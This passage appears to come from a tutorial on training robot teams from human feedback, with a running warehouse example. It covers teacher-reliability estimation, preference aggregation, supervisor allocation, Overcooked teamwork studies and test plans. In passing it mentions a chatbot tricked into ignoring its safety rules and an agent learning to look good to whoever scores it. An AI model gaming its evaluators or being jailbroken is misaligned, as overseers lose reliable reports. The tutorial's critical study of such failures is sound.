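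Like Advise, this calculation assumes that the teachers make mistakes independently. If the two weaker packers stand side by side behind the same stack of boxes, their two disapprovals may amount to only one piece of evidence. The odds would then be 6 to 1, and the probability 86%.

#### Estimating reliability

Nobody usually knows $C_n$ in advance. Yamagata and colleagues estimate it during training by repeating two calculations. The software first uses its current estimate of the teacher's reliability, together with what the agent has learned from the task reward, to work out the probability $P_1$ that an action is the best one. It then updates the teacher's reliability to the expected share of correct signals:

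$$C = \frac{P_1 h^+ + (1 - P_1)\,h^-}{h^+ + h^-}$$

where $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the teacher's approvals and disapprovals of that action. If a packer approved of stepping right 8 times and disapproved twice, and the carrier thinks stepping right is best with probability 0.9, the packer's reliability is $(7.2 + 0.2)/10 = 0.74$. The software averages these estimates over all the situations the agent meets. It gives more weight to situations with more feedback and larger learned values, so estimates from before the agent knows anything hardly count.

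In a small version of Pac-Man, the agent had eight simulated teachers with reliabilities from 0.2 to 0.9, who each commented on a fifth of its actions. All eight reliability estimates converged to the true values, and the agent did better than one that assumed a reliability of 0.8 for every teacher. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) ran similar simulations and found that if the trainer already knows a teacher's reliability, it is better to enter it than to estimate it.

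A simulated teacher who was right 20% of the time was as useful as one who was right 80% of the time, because the software learned to reverse the answers. If the software estimates that a real packer is right only 20% of the time, someone needs to talk to them before the software reverses their answers. The packer may have swapped the two buttons or be watching the wrong robot. Yamagata and colleagues suggest that a low estimate can also mean a problem with the task reward. If the designer rewards speed and the packers care about not breaking glass, careful packers will look unreliable.

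A single estimate per packer may also be too coarse. A packer at the bench can judge how the carrier sets down a box but cannot see what it does in cell 0, so the trainer should keep separate estimates for different parts of the aisle once there is enough feedback.

#### When most teachers are wrong

The carrier's own task reward gives the reliability estimates something to check against. Without one, the software has only the teachers' word. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn a reward model from several people's comparisons and give each person a trust value $\alpha_k$:

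$$P_k(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k (R(\sigma_1) - R(\sigma_2))}}$$

A positive trust value means the software accepts the person's answers, a value near zero means it ignores them, and a negative value means it reverses them. But reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the data fit three good teachers and one who answers backwards exactly as well as one good teacher and three who answer backwards.

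Hosseini and colleagues settle this by majority. They start with a reward of zero everywhere and equal trust in everyone, so the larger group sets the direction of the first steps. The reward came out the right way round in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable teachers and one who tended to answer backwards, but never with one reliable teacher and three who tended to answer backwards. When the reward started with large random values instead of zero, it came out the right way round in only 36% of runs, even with three reliable teachers out of four.

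A few comparisons with known answers would protect against a mistaken majority. The trainer could include pairs in which one carrier delivers its box and the other drops it, and check that the learned reward is higher for the delivery.

*MisoDICE* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) uses language models and preference learning to pick out expert demonstrations from recordings of a team when nobody has labelled their quality. In a mixed group, a single label for the whole recording can be misleading, since the carrier may drive perfectly while the second robot blocks the aisle.

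### When teachers want different things

All these reliability estimates assume there is one right answer. Suppose the carrier can leave boxes at the left or right end of the bench. For eight of the ten packers, the left end saves 1 second per box. The other two cannot reach it and lose 20 seconds each time. Nobody is making a mistake, but software that estimates trust would rate those two as unreliable. It might reverse their answers and count their objections as votes for the left end.

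A reward model trained on everyone's pooled answers also ranks the left end first. Eight in ten prefer it, so its score settles about 1.4 ($\ln 4$) above the right end's. With that choice, the packers would lose an average of 3.2 seconds per box, because their comparisons do not show how strong each packer's preference is.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input "hidden context". Here, the hidden context is whether a packer can reach the left end. They proved that with plenty of data, and with every pair of options compared equally often, a standard reward model ranks options by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives:

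$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{b \in A} p(a, b)$$

where $A$ is the set of options and $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and badly hurts the students who need it.

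People can also gain by answering dishonestly. Suppose three packers rank the left end first, the right end second and a storage shelf last, while two others rank the right end first, the left end second and the shelf last. The left end wins 80% of its comparisons and the right end 70%, so the left end comes first. If the two packers pretend to prefer the shelf to the left end, the left end falls to 60% and the right end comes first.

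#### Telling disagreement from error

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the model learn a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that the input is missing something. They tested this on ratings of chatbot answers, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The model detected the conflict without being told which instructions each rater had followed. Making the model more cautious about options with a wide range also made it much less likely to favour answers from a chatbot that had been tricked into ignoring its safety rules.

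A wide range shows that people differ but not why. To help find out why, the trainer can show packers the same pair again a week later. A packer whose answers each have an independent 60% chance of being right will give the same answer twice 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). One who repeats 95% of their answers and still disagrees with colleagues is not guessing. They may want something different, or they may see the bench from a bad angle and make the same mistake each time, so the trainer should ask them.

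#### Ways to decide

If the disagreement is real, someone has to choose a rule for settling it:

| Rule | Where the carrier puts the box | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the person affected | Right for the two who cannot reach the left end, left for the others | The carrier must know who is working, and two people may share the bench |
| Count preferences | Left | Ignores how much the choice matters, and rewards dishonest answers |
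| Minimise the average cost | Right | Needs a measure of cost that people cannot exaggerate |
| Protect whoever is worst off | Right | One person with an extreme demand can decide for everyone |
| Let a supervisor decide | Wherever the supervisor says | The supervisor may not know about the problem |

When the carrier can tell who is affected, it is usually best for it to follow that person's preferences, because the person's identity is then an ordinary input instead of hidden context. When people must share one behaviour, measures such as seconds taken or boxes dropped are a better basis for choosing it than a count of preferences. Safety limits should not be put to a vote. The trainer should choose the rule before training starts, because pooling people's answers amounts to counting preferences, even if nobody intended that.

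### Which robot gets the coach?

A coach can take over only one robot at a time. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied how to share a few remote supervisors among many robots. All the robots run the same policy, so a correction to one of them trains them all. At each step, the software does the following:

1. Give every robot a priority score based on its situation and the current policy.
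2. Leave each supervisor with their current robot until a minimum time has passed, to prevent constant switching.
3. After that, let them stay if the robot still has high priority.
4. Send free supervisors to the unassisted robots with the highest scores.
5. Leave robots with a score of zero alone, even if a supervisor is free.

The supervisor either drives the robot, which produces training data, or resets one that has fallen or got stuck, which does not. The main difference between the methods is how they score the robots:

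| Method | Who gets help |
|---|---|
| Constraint | Only robots that need a reset |
| Random | Any robot, by chance |
| Fleet-EnsembleDAgger | Robots in unfamiliar situations, then those that need a reset |
| Fleet-ThriftyDAgger | Robots that are uncertain or likely to fail, then those that need a reset |
| C.U.R. | Robots that need a reset, then uncertain ones, then those at risk of needing a reset |

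C.U.R. is the researchers' own proposal. At the start of training, it makes an exception and leaves stuck robots idle so that supervisors can spend their time driving. While the policy is still bad, a robot that is reset will soon get stuck again, so resetting it is a poor use of a supervisor's time.

#### Return on human effort

Hoque and colleagues compare methods by the reward the robots earn for each step of human help. For $M$ supervisors and $N$ robots, the return on human effort is the expected value of

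$$\frac{M}{N} \times \frac{\text{total reward of all robots}}{1 + \text{total steps of human help}}$$

In simulations with 100 robots, C.U.R. scored up to 8.8 times as high as the other methods, though the gap was typically smaller. In a test of C.U.R. on real robots, two people supervised four robot arms over the internet as the arms pushed blocks.

The measure can reward neglect. Here are three plans for 2 supervisors and 10 carriers, with a reward of 1 per delivery:

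| Plan | Deliveries | Steps of help | Return on human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 20 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Reset stuck carriers | 500 | 99 | 1.0 |
| Reset stuck carriers and coach uncertain ones | 600 | 299 | 0.4 |

The plan with almost no deliveries gets the best score. A trainer should therefore first set a minimum number of deliveries, then use the measure to compare only the plans that reach it.

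Fleet-DAgger also assumes the robots work independently, which is not true of robots that share an aisle. A carrier stuck in cell 3 holds up the second robot and the packer, while one stuck in cell 0 may hold up nobody. In a team, the score should include how many others are waiting. The method further assumes all supervisors would respond to a situation in the same way, so it cannot send a difficult case to the most skilled person.

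#### Spending the coach's time well

A teacher who only gives feedback also has limited time, so Erskine and colleagues had a learning agent ask four simulated teachers about the actions it was least sure of. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, the agent chose insulin doses for three virtual patients. Over all of training, the adult's blood glucose was in the healthy range 60.6% of the time without feedback, 80.4% with feedback on random actions and 88.6% with feedback on uncertain ones. For the child, the figures were 36.7%, 49.5% and 54.4%. In a taxi game with many good routes, asking about uncertain actions rather than random ones made almost no difference, perhaps because an agent that is unsure which of two good routes to take will do well with either.

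In *Learning to Cooperate with Human Evaluative Feedback and Demonstrations*, Verma and Acar compared praise with demonstrations for a team of two agents. The agents controlled cannons and had to hit each enemy ship 160 times to destroy it, which was very hard for one cannon alone. The reward depended on how evenly they shared the work. If each made half the hits, each earned 10 points. If one made three quarters of the hits, they earned 7.5 and 2.5 points, half the total for an even split.

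An observer pressed a key whenever the two agents cooperated during the first 60 of 150 games, and each press added 1 to the reward. More praise led to higher scores. Demonstrations also helped, but less. The result comes from one game with a volunteer observer, so it does not show that praise is generally better than demonstrations for teams. The agents had to agree on a target, and a person can easily see when they have done so. A task that needs precise movements might favour demonstrations.

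Because the observer praised the pair, the software did not have to decide which agent deserved the credit. But in a task where one robot can idle while the other works, praise for the pair would also reward the idle one. The researchers slowed the game to give the observer time to react, and added a 1.5-second delay after each kill because the observer tended to hold the key too long.

Correcting machines may be a better use of people's time than fully controlling them. Islam, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*, had people help five simulated drones defend an airport. The drones learned faster from corrections to a trained policy than from demonstrations, and people found correcting them less demanding than controlling them all. No one has yet worked out the best mixture of feedback for a team, though Mattson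 lists combining preferences, corrections and demonstrations for robot teams as planned work.

### Signs that feedback reached the wrong agent

The clearest sign of misassigned feedback is that the wrong robot changes its behaviour. After the packer says "too slow" several times, the carrier waits less, but the second robot still lingers in cell 3. The packer may also repeat the remark, point or start using names. This is easy to spot in a log of each robot's behaviour before and after every remark, but total deliveries may hide it.

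A packer's reliability can also reveal that their remarks are being recorded against the wrong robot. Suppose the software has stored 40 of a packer's remarks against the carrier, but only 12 fit what the carrier was doing, while 34 fit what the second robot was doing. The packer would seem to be right 30% of the time, when in fact they are right 85% of the time about a different robot. The trainer should compare the remarks with each robot's actions before the software ignores or reverses anyone's feedback. If the mix-up affects only one packer, that person has probably confused the names or buttons, but if it affects everyone, the fault is more likely in the software.

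If a language model decides which robot each remark is about, the trainer can test it before training begins, using about 20 sentences for which the correct answer is known. These should include sentences that use colours or "the other one", remarks about both robots, and ambiguous remarks. The model should be able to answer "unclear", in which case the software asks the packer which robot they meant. The software should also keep the original words and the recording, so that the trainer can reassign a remark later and retrain both robots.

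## Practising and testing with human teammates

A carrier that delivers every box in training can still hold up the people it works with. Suppose it practised with a second robot that always backed out of the aisle to make room. The carrier would learn to keep driving, because that is the best policy with that partner. But a packer who steps into cell 3 carrying tape assumes that the carrier will stop.

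Programs that train against copies of themselves have become very strong at competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's mistakes can only help them, but in a team, a partner's mistakes hurt. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example in which an agent makes a choice that is worth 8 if its partner also chooses well, but the partner chooses badly and the team gets 1, the worst result in the game.

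### Sharing a kitchen with people

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two chefs put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. One agent trained with copies of itself, and another with a population of agents all learning at once. A third trained with a model of people, made by behaviour cloning from games between two people. The researchers had only 12 to 17 recorded games for each kitchen, and they set aside about half to build a separate simulated person for testing.

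Sixty people then played in five kitchens, each with one of the three agents. The agent trained with the model of people scored highest in three kitchens, and in the other two it scored about the same as the better of the other agents. Its overall lead over each of the other agents was statistically significant.

The other agents failed because they had fixed habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they would go round in only one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, the agent trained with copies of itself used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while the person filled the other.

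These agents did less badly with real people than with the simulated person. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because real people adapt. In a cramped kitchen, for example, players worked out which way the agent would carry the soup and kept out of its path. So a team's score can rise because the person has learned to work around the machine.

### Training for unfamiliar partners

Ad hoc teamwork means working with unfamiliar partners without agreeing on anything beforehand. A model of people is one way to prepare for it, but someone has to record the people first. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, avoided this with a method called Fictitious Co-Play:

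1. Train 32 agents separately, each with copies of itself, so that they settle on different habits.
2. Save each agent before training, halfway to its final score and at the end. The early versions stand in for beginners.
3. Train a new agent with all the saved partners. These no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

Without the early versions, deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a simulated person and from 8.6 to 1.0 with a partner that moved at random. In a study with 114 people, the new agent scored higher than one trained with a model of people, and participants preferred it. That model was built from half of only five recorded games per kitchen, so the result is better evidence for training with varied partners than against using human data.

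*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only one agent, whose method is designed to find partners with different habits, beat the average score people achieved with an expert human partner.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that more than 700 papers have used *Overcooked* to study unfamiliar partners, and that almost all vary only the partners. Their own study also varied the kitchens. Carroll and colleagues had suggested that agents trained in many kitchens might learn more general habits even when training with copies of themselves, and they were partly right. In a simpler game, where two agents had to meet at the same goal, an agent trained this way coped with new goal positions. When the partner was new too, it scored only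 about half as much as an agent that had also trained with varied partners.

Zhang and colleagues then had 73 people play *Overcooked* with six agents in two kitchens. The researchers' own agent scored highest and people rated it the most adaptable, even though it had not trained in either kitchen and four of the other five had. By the researchers' measure, its practice partners were no more varied overall than those of the rival methods, so the variety of kitchens it trained in probably explains much of its lead. The agent also trained to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which requires it to anticipate its partner. It performed worse with unfamiliar agents when the researchers removed this task.

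Nearly all tests with human teammates pair one person with one machine. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) also tested teams of two people and a machine. Their method rewards an agent for actions that make a teammate more likely to respond usefully, then trains a final agent to steer the team towards patterns that scored well in practice. In a kitchen where the players depend on one another for ingredients, ten two-person teams averaged 479.1 points with this agent, compared with 435.1 and 423.0 with two established methods.

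However, the agent had a significant lead in only two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. The players could not talk, and the game waited until everyone had chosen a move, so the study did not test speech or timing, which both matter in a busy aisle. People also trusted their machine teammates less than their human ones.

### High scores without much teamwork

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, compared a kitchen where neither player could make soup alone with one where either could. They counted hand-offs, in which one player's action makes the other's possible, such as putting an onion on a counter for the other to pick up. A hand-off counted as constructive only if the object ended up in a finished order and the players did not just pass it back and forth. The second condition excludes behaviour like the carrier's shuttling.

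Four published types of agent played with students. The agents left 70% to 98% of people's attempted hand-offs unanswered when cooperation was optional, and 37% to 41% when it was necessary. The correlation between a team's score and its constructive hand-offs was 0.19 when cooperation was optional and 0.81 when it was necessary.

Some of the unanswered attempts may not have been invitations, since a person can put an onion down just to free their hands. The low correlation is still a good reason not to treat the score as a measure of teamwork. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), too, the score stayed level while the shares of deliveries made by the person and the machine changed.

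### Swapping roles

Human teams sometimes practise by doing each other's jobs, which is called cross-training. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, adapted this for a person who places screws and a robot that drills them. The procedure repeats three steps:

1. Both practise in their own roles. The software counts what the person does in each situation and updates its estimate of what they will do next.
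2. They swap roles. The software adds a fixed reward to each action the person chooses while doing the robot's job.
3. The software calculates a new policy for the robot from the estimates and the rewards.

People therefore show how they work when they play their own role, and what they want from the robot when they play its role.

The designer also has to decide how much to trust the initial estimates, because trusting them too much makes the robot adapt slowly. Suppose the carrier's software starts with two imaginary observations, one in which the packer clears the left end of the bench first and one in which the packer clears the right end first. If the packer then clears the left end first in five of six rounds, the estimate for "left" becomes $(5+1)/(6+2) = 0.75$. With 20 imaginary observations, split evenly, it would be only $15/26$, or about 0.58.

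Nikolaidis and Shah tested cross-training with 36 people. Some participants liked to place all the screws before any drilling, while others wanted each screw drilled before they placed the next. The robot always started with a plan that differed from the person's preference. One group practised by swapping roles in a simulator. The other stayed in their own role and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad. Everyone then worked with the real robot.

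| Measure | Swapped roles | Rated actions |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's planned actions that matched the person's preference | 96% | 75% |
| Time when both were moving | 5.44 seconds | 3.18 seconds |
| Time the person spent waiting | 7.19 seconds | 10.17 seconds |
| Time the robot spent waiting | 4.61 seconds | 9.22 seconds |
| Agreement that the robot was trustworthy, out of 5 | 4.05 | 3.00 |

The times come from the 20 people who preferred to place one screw while the robot drilled another. The paper reports that people who swapped roles waited 41% less than the other group, but its averages show that they waited 29% less and that the other group waited 41% longer.

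The robot also became more certain of what people would do next. Nikolaidis and Shah measured its uncertainty with the entropy rate:

$$H = -\sum_s \mu(s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s)\,\log T(s' \mid s)$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is how often situation $s$ occurs, and $T(s' \mid s)$ is the estimated probability that $s'$ comes next if the robot acts as the person prefers. With logarithms to base 2, two equally likely next steps give an uncertainty of 1 bit, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.47 bits. Among people who swapped roles, the final uncertainty differed significantly between those who changed their preferred method during training and those who kept it. A trainer could therefore treat a sudden rise in uncertainty as a sign that a packer has changed habits.

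The experiment does not show that swapping roles itself caused the improvement, because people who swapped also demonstrated the robot's job, while the other group only gave ratings, which the robot treated as rewards. The evidence on praise suggests that treating ratings as rewards is a poor way to use them. Swapping also took slightly longer, and Nikolaidis and Shah did not compare how quickly the two groups finished the real task. Still, if the warehouse has a simulator, a few rounds in which the packer drives the carrier and the software plays the packer would be easy to try.

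### What the teacher thinks the robot has learned

A person who teaches a robot usually cannot see when its software changes. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, sort studies by how closely teaching and learning are linked:

| Link | When the robot learns | Example in the aisle |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | The packer corrects a carrier whose software is fixed |
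| Singular | Once, after the teaching ends | The carrier trains overnight on the day's recordings |
| Iterative | After each run or stage | The carrier trains after every delivery |
| Step | All the time | The carrier updates after every move |

Some systems combine levels, for example by adjusting grip continuously but revising routes overnight. The review covers 20 studies selected from a reference list of 195. None had a robot that learned only by continuous updates, though a few combined continuous learning with occasional feedback.

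People often thought a robot was learning if it looked in the right direction or responded promptly, even when its behaviour followed a script. Teachers wasted effort exaggerating their movements and adjusting their timing to help it. A packer's impression that the carrier is improving is therefore not evidence that it is.

People choose what to show next by looking at the last attempt, so visible changes affect how they teach. If the carrier now waits for a clear bench, the packer can move on to teaching where the boxes should go. If the carrier only learns overnight, the packer may repeat the same correction all afternoon, and the recordings will contain 20 examples of one lesson and none of the next. In one study in the review, people who gave all their demonstrations before training began repeated themselves more and reported more mental effort than people whose robot learned as it went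 along and asked for particular examples.

People can change what they teach even when a robot only appears to be making progress. In another study, people cared more about variety when the robot moved to a new position between demonstrations, though it trained only once, at the end. Dallas and colleagues did not do a systematic review, and the studies differed in more than the timing of learning, so these are patterns rather than measured effects. A sensible precaution is for the carrier to acknowledge a correction and tell the packer when it will take effect.

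Teachers also differ in skill. Gombolay, in *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability*, criticises researchers for treating people as "oracles" whose feedback is always right. People can even become worse teachers with practice if they can only watch the robot's attempts and can't see how it makes decisions.

Software can learn that a particular person corrects too late or too strongly and adjust that person's recorded corrections before the robot trains on them. It can also tell the person how to improve, which Gombolay reports led to better robot performance. If people make mistakes because their workload is heavy, they can demonstrate a smaller version of the problem instead. The trainer should judge explanations by whether they improve people's teaching, because people sometimes prefer explanations that help them less.

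### A test plan

The tests should start with the cheapest and end with the ones closest to real work.

1. **Simulated teachers.** The trainer should vary their skill, delays, mistakes and silences, and should not reuse the simulated people from training. These tests are good for finding faults but not for choosing the best agent. In Biswas and colleagues' optional-cooperation kitchen, the agent that scored highest with a simulated person came third with real people, and one of the two that scored lowest came first. Mirsky and colleagues also warn that simulated partners cannot replace human evidence about learning, trust or autonomy.
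2. **Real teachers.** These should include beginners, who need time to learn the controls. The order in which people meet different carriers should vary, because people improve with practice too. Each packer should also work with a carrier that cannot learn, without being told which one it is. Any improvement with that carrier must come from the packer.
3. **New partners.** The trained carrier should work with packers who did not teach it, and the experienced packers should work with an untrained copy. The first pairing shows whether the carrier's lessons are useful to other people. The second shows how much the packers have learned to compensate for its mistakes.
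4. **New goals.** *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who wanted to cook only tomato soup. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play ignored this and spoiled the orders by adding onions. In the aisle, the packer could start using the other end of the bench, and the trainer could count how many boxes arrive before the carrier follows.
5. **A later session without reminders.** After a week, the trainer should recreate the situations in which the packer corrected the carrier and see what it does. The packer should also do some of the work alone, to show whether their own skills have lasted.

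### What to measure

No single number is enough, because each can improve for the wrong reason:

| Measure | How to record it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Team result | Boxes delivered per hour | A person doing the machine's share, or ignored offers of help |
| Corrections per hour | Takeovers, remarks and button presses | A packer who has given up, or who fixes mistakes without saying anything |
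| Corrections retained | Share of corrected mistakes that do not return in the same situation | A carrier that remembers one case but not the rule, or remembers a bad correction |
| Recovery from misunderstanding | Time from the first wrong move until both are working towards the same goal again | A person who always gives way |
| What the person has learned | Tests of the job alone, and of predicting the carrier's next move | Knowledge of one carrier's quirks that is useless with another |

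Collisions per delivery is a useful additional measure in a narrow aisle. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) used it with 40 people. The trainer should also check the results against video, since an agent may learn to look good to whoever scores it or depend on its coach.

The following figures are invented. One packer works for four hours with each of two carriers and returns a week later:

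| Measure | Carrier A | Carrier B |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries per hour | 42 | 40 |
| Corrections per hour | 2 | 5 |
| Mistakes per hour, counted on video | 10 | 6 |
| Corrections retained after a week | 2 of 8 | 15 of 20 |
| Average recovery time | 45 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Carrier's moves the packer predicted correctly, before and after | 11, then 12 of 20 | 11, then 17 of 20 |

The packer corrected just 2 of Carrier A's 10 mistakes per hour and dealt with the other 8 without comment. If a correction takes 20 seconds and tidying up after an uncorrected mistake takes 30, Carrier A takes up $2 \times 20 + 8 \times 30 = 280$ seconds of the packer's time an hour, while Carrier B takes up $5 \times 20 + 1 \times 30 = 130$. Carrier A therefore makes two more deliveries but takes up 150 more seconds of the packer's time. A manager who saw only the first two rows would miss this extra time and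 choose Carrier A.

Carrier B is also likely to improve further, because it kept three quarters of its corrections and Carrier A kept only a quarter. But the packer may have been more willing to correct Carrier B, perhaps because it responded. The trainer should therefore repeat the comparison with other packers and reverse the order for half of them.
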